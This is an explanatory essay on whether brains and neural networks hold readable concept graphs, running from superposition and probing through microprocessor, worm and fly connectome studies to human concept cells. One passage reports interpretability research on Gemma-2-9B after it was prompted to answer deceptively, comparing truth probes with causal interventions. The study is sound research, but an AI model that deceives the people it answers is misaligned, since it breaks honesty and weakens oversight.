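# Do Brains and Neural Networks Contain a Readable Concept Graph?

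## What a concept graph would be, and what counts as evidence for one

A concept graph describes a system as a set of concepts (the nodes) and the relations between them (the edges). Psychologists draw such graphs of human memory, and AI researchers draw them of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these researchers hope that something inside the brain or the machine corresponds to the node "dog", and something else to the link between "dog" and "wolf".

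A common view is that brains and deep networks (artificial neural networks with many layers) are too tangled for dissection to reveal recognisable concepts, so we can learn how they are organised only from their outputs. In the debate over mapping ChatGPT's concepts, Albrecht notes that we know people by conversing with them. The view is somewhat persuasive for people, but whether it holds for machines or small animals depends on what "black box" means.

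### Two meanings of "black box"

Sometimes "black box" means a system whose inside the observer cannot access, such as another person in a conversation or a commercial model used through a website. People also use the phrase for a system that is fully open to inspection but that they still do not understand. An open-weight model, whose developer has published all the numbers that define it, is a black box only in this second sense. So is a worm for which biologists have completed a connectome, a map of every neuron and every synapse between them.

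According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers with full access to a language model can read every parameter (the numbers that describe the network's connections) and record the output of every component for any prompt. The magazine compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain with a separate electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers still give little help in predicting the response to a new prompt. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) notes that engineers understand the hardware down to its logic gates, wrote the software as a defined series of matrix multiplications, and chose the training objective, yet cannot derive from all this the procedure that the trained network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference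 between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that an artificial network is a closed and controlled system, in which an experimenter can observe and change any state at will. This removes the problem of hidden variables, which is common in causal research, but leaves the problem of finding a simple description among the details. Researchers studying a living human brain face both problems. A scanner typically averages activity over cubes of 27 cubic millimetres, each of which, Keller and Eisenmann note, holds hundreds of thousands of neurons.

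### Three kinds of edge

Most people would judge the concepts "Dallas" and "Austin" to be closely related, since both are cities in Texas. An edge that records such a judgement is a relatedness edge. It has a strength but no direction, like the link between "dog" and "wolf".

A transition edge records which item follows another. Suppose someone is listing words and says "Dallas". The next word may well be "Texas". But "Texas" has many more likely successors, so the probability that "Dallas" follows "Texas" may be much lower. A street map also consists of transition edges, since each street leads from one corner to another.

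Causal influence concerns what happens inside the system when one of its states changes. Keller and Eisenmann describe a case in which Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph, which charts influences inside a model for one prompt, showed an edge from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. If those edges are right, damping the internal state for Texas should weaken the answer "Austin".

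These graphs can have the same nodes but different edges. Dallas and Houston are closely related because both are in Texas, yet strengthening a network's representation of Dallas might not change its representation of Houston. A causal path may also exist when the network answers a question about state capitals but not when it answers one about football, even though the three concepts are equally related in both cases. Ratings are therefore evidence about relatedness, and recorded sequences are evidence about transitions, but neither shows which concepts influence which.

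### How an artificial network stores concepts

An artificial neuron receives numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a single number, its activation. The list of activations at one layer is called an activation vector. Just as two numbers mark a point on a flat sheet, the activations of several thousand neurons mark a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

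A concept graph would be easy to find if each concept had its own neuron. Some neurons come close to this, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says this seems to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The paper instead works with features, which are directions in the space of activations that each represent one property or concept. When several features are active, the network adds their directions together, each scaled by its strength. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so the network must let directions overlap to hold a third feature. Storing more features than there are neurons in this way is called superposition.

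In a small example, two neurons represent three concepts, with Texas along (1, 0), violin along (−0.5, 0.87) and mould along (−0.5, −0.87). Each direction has length 1 and is 120 degrees from the other two. Reading a concept from the activation vector means multiplying the vector by that concept's direction, number by number, and adding the products. When the activation vector equals one concept's direction, the reading is 1 for that concept and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, for each of the others.

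| Active concepts | Activation vector | Texas reads | Violin reads | Mould reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Texas and violin | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 readings are interference. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, after which a single active concept comes out perfectly. Two active concepts come out at half strength, because each subtracts 0.5 from the other. With all three active, the arrows cancel and the network is in the same state as when none are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and observe that no decoder could tell those two situations apart. An electrode recording only the second neuron would find it silent for Texas, positive for violin and negative for mould, so nobody who studied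 that neuron alone would guess the arrangement.

Such a code is useful when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features with two neurons. When the features were often active, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Wide layers have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

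It is less certain how well this account fits large trained networks. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues show that rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features remain perpendicular. Nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. Some concepts also seem to occupy curves or several dimensions instead of one direction. Anyone drawing a concept graph of a network therefore has to estimate the nodes first, and a mistake in a node makes every edge attached to it unreliable.

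### Evidence from behaviour

Behaviour is the weakest of the three grades of evidence. It covers everything observable from outside, including answers, choices, reaction times and the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Behaviour can refute a proposed graph if the graph predicts answers that the system does not give. It can also be enough if the aim is only to forecast more behaviour.

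Evidence from inputs and outputs is limited by underdetermination, which means that several internal organisations fit the same evidence. A machine that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. The answers are identical for every possible input, so we couldn't work out the order even from a complete record of them.

Different neural circuits can produce the same output. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes work by the neuroscientist Eve Marder on the small circuit that drives the pyloric rhythm in crustaceans. Two simulated versions of the circuit, with entirely different ion channels and synapses, produce the same firing pattern, and recordings from animals confirm that real circuits vary in this way. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has far more adjustable quantities than its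 output has dimensions, so many circuits must produce the same output. Stress can reveal the hidden differences. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* reports that at extreme temperatures the rhythm breaks down in different ways in different animals. Observing a system in unusual conditions therefore reduces the number of mechanisms that could explain its behavior, though seldom to one.

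### Reading the inside with a probe

A probe is a simple model trained to read one property off a network's activations. In one study that Keller and Eisenmann describe, researchers fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, and recorded its activations partway through the network. Their probe was a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the activations to a threshold. It separated true from false test statements with 94% accuracy. Neuroscientists do essentially the same with brain scans.

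A result like that shows that the information is present in a form that a simple reader can extract, but not that the network uses it. If the adding machine had a neuron that copied the third number, but all of the neuron's outgoing connections had weight zero, a probe could read the number from it perfectly, yet deleting the neuron would not change the machine's output. Geiger and colleagues construct a network with this property to make the argument formal. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method, and remarks that early work largely took the model's use of the information for granted. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that a similar assumption in brain research is false. This assumption, which they call the "decoder's dictum", is that if researchers can decode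 information from neural activity, then that is strong evidence of what the activity represents.

A poor probe score is also ambiguous, since it may only mean that the probe was the wrong kind. Shi and colleagues put two sparse features into a single neuron, one raising its value and the other lowering it. The best linear probe recovers half of each feature's variation, however rarely the two coincide. A probe that can discard negative values approaches perfect recovery as the features coincide less often. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* argues that the amount of information available from brain scans also depends on the decoding method.

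The label on a node is a hypothesis, because researchers define the concept they are looking for by examples, and examples fit more than one concept. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes an image classifier with a part that responds to aeroplanes. The network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

### Intervention

An intervention deliberately changes an internal state to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues developed a version called the interchange intervention. Suppose we hypothesise that a group of neurons in the adding machine holds the sum of the first two numbers. We run the machine on 4, 5, 6 and save that group's activations. Then we run it on 1, 2, 3 and, halfway through, replace the group's activations with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be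 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the group holds only a copy of the sum that the machine doesn't use, the output will still be 6, even if a probe can read the sum from that group.

In real models, probes and interventions can pick out very different features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into candidate features and ranked these twice, by how well they aligned with the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, while removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6% and removing random ones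 flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a concept graph itself. Its edges are "part of" and similar relations, such as those linking Tokyo to Japan and Japan to Asia. For each parent concept, the researchers estimated a direction from the model's activations and checked whether it identified the right parent for concepts in branches of the hierarchy they had held back. Then, for the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether Germany now scored above France. In Llama 3.2 3B, on a hierarchy of organisms, the directions identified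 the parent 90% of the time and steered the answer 65% of the time. In Qwen3 14B the figures were 80% and 12%. The larger model may represent the hierarchy but make little use of it for this task, or it may use a version that lies along directions the method didn't find.

Interventions can also mislead. They can leave part of the target property in place or damage other properties that go along with it, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) discusses both faults. When an intervention has no effect, the component may still matter, because other components may have compensated. Quanta Magazine describes "emergent self-repair" in language models, where other components take over the work of one that researchers have switched off. Brain researchers have run into a similar problem with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey brain whose neurons carry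 signals about an upcoming decision. Some experimenters silenced it and found no loss of accuracy in judging the direction of motion. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* suggests, based on this result, that the signals may be feedback from the regions that make the decision. But *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that silencing does cause deficits, which then disappear through compensation on two time scales.

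Even flawless interventions may not single out one organisation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons of each could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each passed the interchange test. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, in 159 placements altogether.

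Language models are very different from this toy, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several operations at once. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten digits, and they see no reason to assume that scale removes the problem. One response is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the system well enough for the purpose. Another is to set a stricter standard, such as the top level of Shi and colleagues' six-level scale of claims about features, which is for accounts that correctly predict the results of interventions they were not fitted to. A researcher can also test the method of inference on a system whose correct structure, the ground truth, is already known.

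## Complete wiring diagrams: a microchip, a worm and a fly

Engineers designed the computer chip and know what every part of it does, so researchers can test the methods of brain research on a chip and check the results against what is known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502 as if it were a brain. The 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and an almost identical chip ran the Atari video game console.

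An earlier project, Visual6502, had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. A simulation built from this wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as the chip's behaviours. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play them.

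Engineers describe the chip as a hierarchy. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. Small stores called registers hold the numbers in use, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a clock synchronizes the steps. The adder consists of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of the methods would lead a researcher towards this description.

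### Patterns in the wiring and the activity

They began with the wiring, using an algorithm to group the transistors around three registers by their patterns of connection, much as neuroscientists sort neurons into cell types. One group held transistors that store a digital state. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared line. These groups reflect the design, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nobody could tell from the groups that the chip executes a list of instructions.

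For the next analyses, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", like the electrical pulse of a neuron. Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of a stimulus, which gives a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five that the paper shows has a direct role in setting it. Their tuning probably arose because the stages of a game differ in both brightness and computation.

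Correlations between transistors were no more revealing. In a sample of 64 transistors during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was badly wrong about how many would switch together. Real neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

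Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity over patches of the chip, to imitate the electrical signals that neuroscientists record from patches of brain tissue. The averages had rhythms that differed from region to region, but these were by-products of the computation. They used a method called Granger causality to infer a graph of influences from the same averages. It draws an edge from region A to region B if A's past activity helps predict B's future better than B's own past does alone. Despite its name, the method measures prediction, so its edges are closer to transition edges than to causal ones. Some edges were right, such as the one from the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong the method linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

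The last method, dimension reduction, summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors together as a mixture of a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. Two of the six followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. The method succeeded in finding variables that matter, but the researchers could name them only because they had a list of candidates, and finding the clock signal did not show what the clock was timing.

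### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what an animal or a patient can no longer do after losing it. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by disabling one transistor at a time. They forced the transistor permanently on, restarted each game and checked whether the game drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
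|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.) The chip's transistors implement simple operations that are available to any program, so it would be misleading to call a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", as if it contained knowledge of the game.

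The result could arise, for example, in an adder, which adds binary numbers column by column and carries a 1 to the next column when necessary. Suppose disabling one transistor spoils the carry from the fourth column to the fifth, and Donkey Kong happens to be the only one of the three games that needs this carry before its first frame. Then disabling the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. But the transistor's function is to carry a 1, so disabling it would also stop a fourth game that needed the same carry, and would not stop a version of Donkey Kong that avoided the sum.

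The intervention is clean, and it shows that Donkey Kong cannot start without this transistor. The mistake is to label the transistor with the behaviour it affected, because that label depends on which behaviours the experimenter compared. Testing more games could only shrink the set of transistors that seem specific to Donkey Kong.

Lesions can reveal more about function if the behaviour isolates one operation. Jonas and Kording suggest making the processor repeat the same arithmetic at every step, so that any transistor whose loss stops it must matter for that arithmetic. Even then, a transistor that supplies the adder with power or timing would look as important as one that adds. In animals, behaviours that require only one aspect of the brain are very hard to find.

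### What a chip can tell us about brains

A chip differs from a brain in ways that might make these failures irrelevant to neuroscience. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas brains evolved. The chip executes instructions one at a time, while neurons work in parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The chip is also fragile, and disabling a single transistor stopped all three games in 44% of cases.

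Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* emphasises this fragility. A damaged chip tends either to crash or to run, but damage to a brain usually alters behaviour more subtly. In one experiment the essay describes, Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish. Losing some groups made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected, but losing neurons in an area thought to be important for swimming and posture made them swim more often. Graded effects like these carry more information than a crash, though they are not obviously easier to interpret.

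Benster also objects that Jonas and Kording left out a better experiment: stimulating parts of the system directly. A researcher could vary the inputs to one transistor until its behaviour was clear, do the same for small groups to discover the logic gates, and then move on to circuits such as the adder. Combined with the wiring, this might well recover the engineers' hierarchy. Benster concedes that it is harder to see how to proceed in a brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has such a hierarchy.

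Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They call their use of the methods naïve and suggest improvements, including controlling exactly which code runs during a lesion and comparing several processors. They also point out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study than a brain, since it is small, deterministic and completely open to experiment. Their main reply is that researchers should first show that their methods succeed on a system whose workings are known. On a project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas writes that without such a system neuroscientists face a circular problem, because they need data to test their algorithms but need the algorithms to tell whether the data will be useful.

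This seems right as a claim about methods. The chip shows that standard analyses can produce tuning curves, rhythms and lesion effects that look meaningful but mislead, though it doesn't show how often this happens in brains. The wiring diagram still let Jonas and Kording build a simulation that could run video games, because all the transistors respond to their inputs in the same known way. Neurons differ in how they respond to their inputs, and biologists have not measured how each one responds.

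### The worm: signals outside the wiring

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that a major gap remained in the ventral cord. The edges of a connectome, or wiring diagram, are physical contacts through which one neuron could influence another. To find out which neurons influence which others, someone has to stimulate neurons and observe the effects.

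In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) mapped how neurons in most of the worm's head affect one another. They engineered worms whose neurons fire under a particular light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron and recorded the others. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, about 6%, the second neuron responded to stimulation of the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. These pairs form a graph of causal influence, in which an edge may represent a signal that passed through several intermediate neurons.

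To compare this graph with the anatomy, Randi and colleagues simulated the same stimulations. They took the strengths of the connections from the connectome and estimated from gene expression whether each one excites or inhibits. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs R² was below 0, which means the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average measured response every time. Many pairs of neurons with a direct synaptic connection showed no functional connection.

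Part of the problem is that a synapse's appearance does not reveal its sign or strength. The neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY by releasing glutamate, but its overall effect is to excite AIY, because it also releases other chemicals called neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the sign and strength of every wired connection in their simulation to the measurements. This improved the match, but it remained poor, which suggested that some signals were travelling outside the wiring.

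Neuropeptides drift through the fluid between cells and can affect any neuron with the right receptor, even one that doesn't touch the neuron that released them. When Randi and colleagues stimulated RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing connections, three types of neuron responded, though the simulation had predicted they would stay silent. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases. In mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides, the responses shrank or disappeared. A search of the atlas found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides.

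The atlas has limits too. The engineered worms moved much more slowly than normal ones, and Randi and colleagues held them still during the recordings. Because the test was strict, the 6% is a lower bound. Some of the disagreement with anatomy may also come from wrong assumptions in the simulation, such as those about how quickly neurons respond. But the atlas was better than the anatomical model at predicting which neurons become active together without stimulation.

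More recent work on the worm still finds a gap. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from September 2026, sorts neurons into groups that synchronise in a simulation of the wiring. These groups differ from those other researchers have found in the atlas, although the two sets of neurons do not match exactly. The simulation leaves out signalling outside synapses. Biologists can now start to add it because they have maps of the worm's gene expression, neurotransmitters and neuropeptide receptors to use alongside the wiring, as *CeDNe* describes.

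### The fly: from sugar to the proboscis

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a far larger brain than the worm. The FlyWire project's connectome of an adult female, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The first models built on it predicted function surprisingly well, even though the larger diagram might be expected to make prediction harder.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of the FlyWire brain and treated them all alike. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming spikes raise or lower the voltage, depending on whether the sending neuron's predicted transmitter excites or inhibits, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses. The voltage then leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires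 and resets. With the published settings, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The model had one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse, and involved no training.

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube through which it eats. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made a motor neuron called MN9 fire, which in a real fly lifts the largest part of the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them also made the proboscis extend. The model was therefore right about 95% of the time, although always guessing "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. Of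 all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct, or 84% if this experiment is excluded.

The model also made a new prediction about taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work suggested attract flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to silence it when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both the inhibition and its limit.

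Lesions were more informative here than on the chip. Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons in the model to predict which ones a fly needs to extend its proboscis towards water. In real flies, five of the six neurons they tested from this list were necessary, compared with one of five predicted to be unnecessary. The researchers had a specific behaviour and a proposed pathway, so they could use lesions to test a prediction instead of to label what each part does. They also knew where the pathway began and ended, because earlier experiments had identified the neurons that sense sugar or water and the one that moves the proboscis. The wiring diagram alone would not have identified these neurons.

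Most of the errors have clear explanations. The neuron type Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect. The model also missed the importance of a type called Usnea. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if its neurons had been silenced, so its signals, like those of RID in the worm, may not appear in the wiring diagram.

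### The fly: detecting motion

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead used a computer to search for properties that would let the network detect motion. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type shared their properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. The researchers adjusted these, without using recordings of neural activity from flies, until the network and a small decoder could estimate the direction and speed of motion in video clips.

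They then compared the simulated neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond to brightening and others to darkening. The models' median response had the right preference for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments. The models also identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors. Both the wiring and the task mattered. With random settings, the network still got the preferences for brightening or darkening right but predicted direction poorly. Networks built only from the connections between cell types, without those between individual neurons, did badly even after training.

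However, the training had more than one solution. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task. In some, a cell called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in flies. In others it responded to downward motion, with almost the same average error on the task (5.316, compared with 5.297 for the upward group), and in a third group it had no preferred direction. In the downward group, two of the cells that feed T4c had also swapped their preferences for light and dark, so measuring T4c in a fly is enough to rule out the wrong settings for those two cells as well. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) have shown more generally that wiring often doesn't determine a network's activity, and that recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can resolve this.

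Lappalainen and colleagues also tested their method on artificial networks, where they could check its predictions. They built networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies to do the same task using only the originals' wiring. When each network had 10% of its possible connections, the activity of neurons in the copies had a median correlation of 0.85 with the originals. With 80% of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38, because a densely connected network can do the task in many more ways. This suggests that the method works for flies partly because their brains are sparsely connected. Adding noisy measurements of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

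*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested the 50 fly models on behaviour outside their training. Real flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of light and dark stripes. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 models would respond in the same direction as the flies, but only 3 did for each version of the pattern, and none did for both. The models also differed in mechanism. In 40 of them, silencing T4 and T5 largely abolished the response to motion in a set of test clips, but in the other 10 it did not. Together, the wiring and the task greatly narrowed the possibilities but still allowed more than one mechanism.

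### An untrained nervous system in a body

The FlyWire diagram stops at the neck. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents a fruit fly connectome that includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs. It is the first to cover the whole central nervous system of an animal with limbs. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used it to simulate 172,433 neurons, keeping all of Shiu and colleagues' settings and without any training.

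They first stimulated 15 pathways with known roles, after writing down what would count as success. Seven passed. A signal generally got through if the pathway supplied at least 2% of its target's input synapses, and the pathways supplying 0.03% or less failed. The exact boundary depends on the model's settings, but it helps indicate where wiring is likely to be enough. Several of the other failures point to things a wiring diagram leaves out or gets wrong.

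| Missing or wrong | Example in the fly | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical synapses | The giant fibre, which triggers escape jumps, drives its motor neuron partly through direct electrical contact | The signal stops until researchers add the contact by hand |
| Ongoing activity | Steering neurons turn the fly by reducing leg activity on one side | In a silent network there is nothing to reduce, and the fly turns the wrong way |
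| Signs of synapses | The APL neuron inhibits the Kenyon cells, which represent odours | Software misread its transmitter from the images, so it excites them |
| Strengths of synapses | One class of neurons excites the odour pathway only moderately | At face value, 68% of Kenyon cells respond to an odour, against 5–10% in real flies |

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body and let it walk through arenas containing 32 odour sources, of which it reached 95%. When they shuffled which neurons were connected, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, it reached 18%. The network also needed sensory feedback from the body. With the senses disconnected, the fly reached only 2% when the researchers replayed the same leg commands from a slightly different starting direction.

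A hand-written rule, rather than the wiring, steered the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network supplied a single number, which came from neurons in the mushroom body (the fly's centre for learning about odours) and set whether the fly approached and how strongly. In one arena, flies without a mushroom body reached none of three sources, but they reached all three when the researchers replaced the missing number with a constant. The experiment does show that the measured wiring carries the odour signal through several layers of neurons to the right place.

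The lesions here were also better controlled than those on the chip. With an equally large random set of neurons removed, the fly still reached 2.55 of the three sources on average, and removing the mushroom body hardly affected walking. Together with the rescue by a constant, these results place the fault at the mushroom body's output, not in the legs.

### How much credit belongs to the wiring

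A network built from a connectome may perform a task because of its wiring or because of how researchers trained the rest of the system. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports training the strengths of the fly's connections until the network could add numbers such as 38 and 45, a task flies don't perform. Minnick and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly. Success after training is therefore weak evidence that a circuit evolved for that task.

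Comparing the real wiring with a shuffled version can also be misleading. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that researchers often adjust the unmeasured properties of neurons until the real wiring works and then give the same settings to the shuffled one. This favours the real wiring even if it is no better. In a test on artificial data, Liu made the real wiring slightly worse on average (by 0.015) but better under some settings. The usual comparison still gave it an advantage of 0.028.

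In Liu's model of the mushroom body, the real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons scored 0.09 higher on memory than a shuffled version, even when each wiring had its own best settings. But when Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower than the shuffled one. With the mix of active cell types that imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Since flies can learn, this is evidence against the model, not against the fly's wiring. Other conclusions held in every version of the comparison, including that keeping reward and punishment signals separate improves learning.

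The same concern applies to Shiu and colleagues' strongest evidence that the wiring matters. In their model, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths and in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones. But they had chosen the effect per synapse so that sugar would activate MN9 in the real wiring. With a larger effect, sugar might have activated MN9 in more of the shuffled simulations too. The concern applies less to the model's correct predictions about individual neurons, because the researchers had not used them to choose the effect per synapse.

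The diagrams also contain errors. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) found that two reconstructions of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading can differ as much as the circuits of two flies do, and that the differences can break trained models. A Kenyon cell has about 37 outgoing synaptic links on average in the connectome that Minnick and colleagues used, compared with about 200 in an earlier connectome.

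Some researchers now use a connectome as a starting point for experiments on causal influence. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes estimating how strongly each neuron affects the others by using the wiring as a first guess, which data from stimulation can then correct. Starting with this guess greatly reduces the amount of stimulation needed. Deciding how much to trust the wiring is difficult, because a method that ruled out every pair of neurons without a synapse between them would have missed RID's influence in the worm.

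## Concept cells in the human brain

Biologists have mapped the wiring of the worm and the fly but can rarely say what a given neuron stands for. Nobody has a comparable map of the human brain, but researchers at a few hospitals can record single neurons while a patient looks at pictures, recalls stories and explains which people and places belong together. Some of these neurons fire for one person, place or thing, whether the patient sees a photograph or reads a name. Neuroscientists call them concept cells, and they are the nearest thing to a concept node that anyone has directly observed in a brain.

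### How researchers record single human neurons

Drugs do not control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp electrodes do not locate that tissue, surgeons insert thin probes into the suspected areas and monitor the patient for up to two weeks. These areas often include the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that contains the hippocampus and amygdala and is essential for forming new memories.

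In *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) describe how researchers use this opportunity. They thread microwires, each 0.04 millimetres thick, through the hollow probe so that their ends stick out a few millimetres past its tip. Each wire picks up spikes from several neurons at once, and software sorts the spikes by shape to separate the neurons. One wire recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. Only 4% of them came from a neuron that responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and 1% from one that responded to the Taj Mahal. The Taj Mahal response was not apparent before the sorting. When the software cannot separate a few neurons, researchers count them together as one "unit".

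Nobody knows in advance what a neuron will respond to, so researchers start with a screening session. The patient sees about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and often their own relatives, six times each. The researchers then test the responsive cells further within a few hours, before the recording conditions change.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

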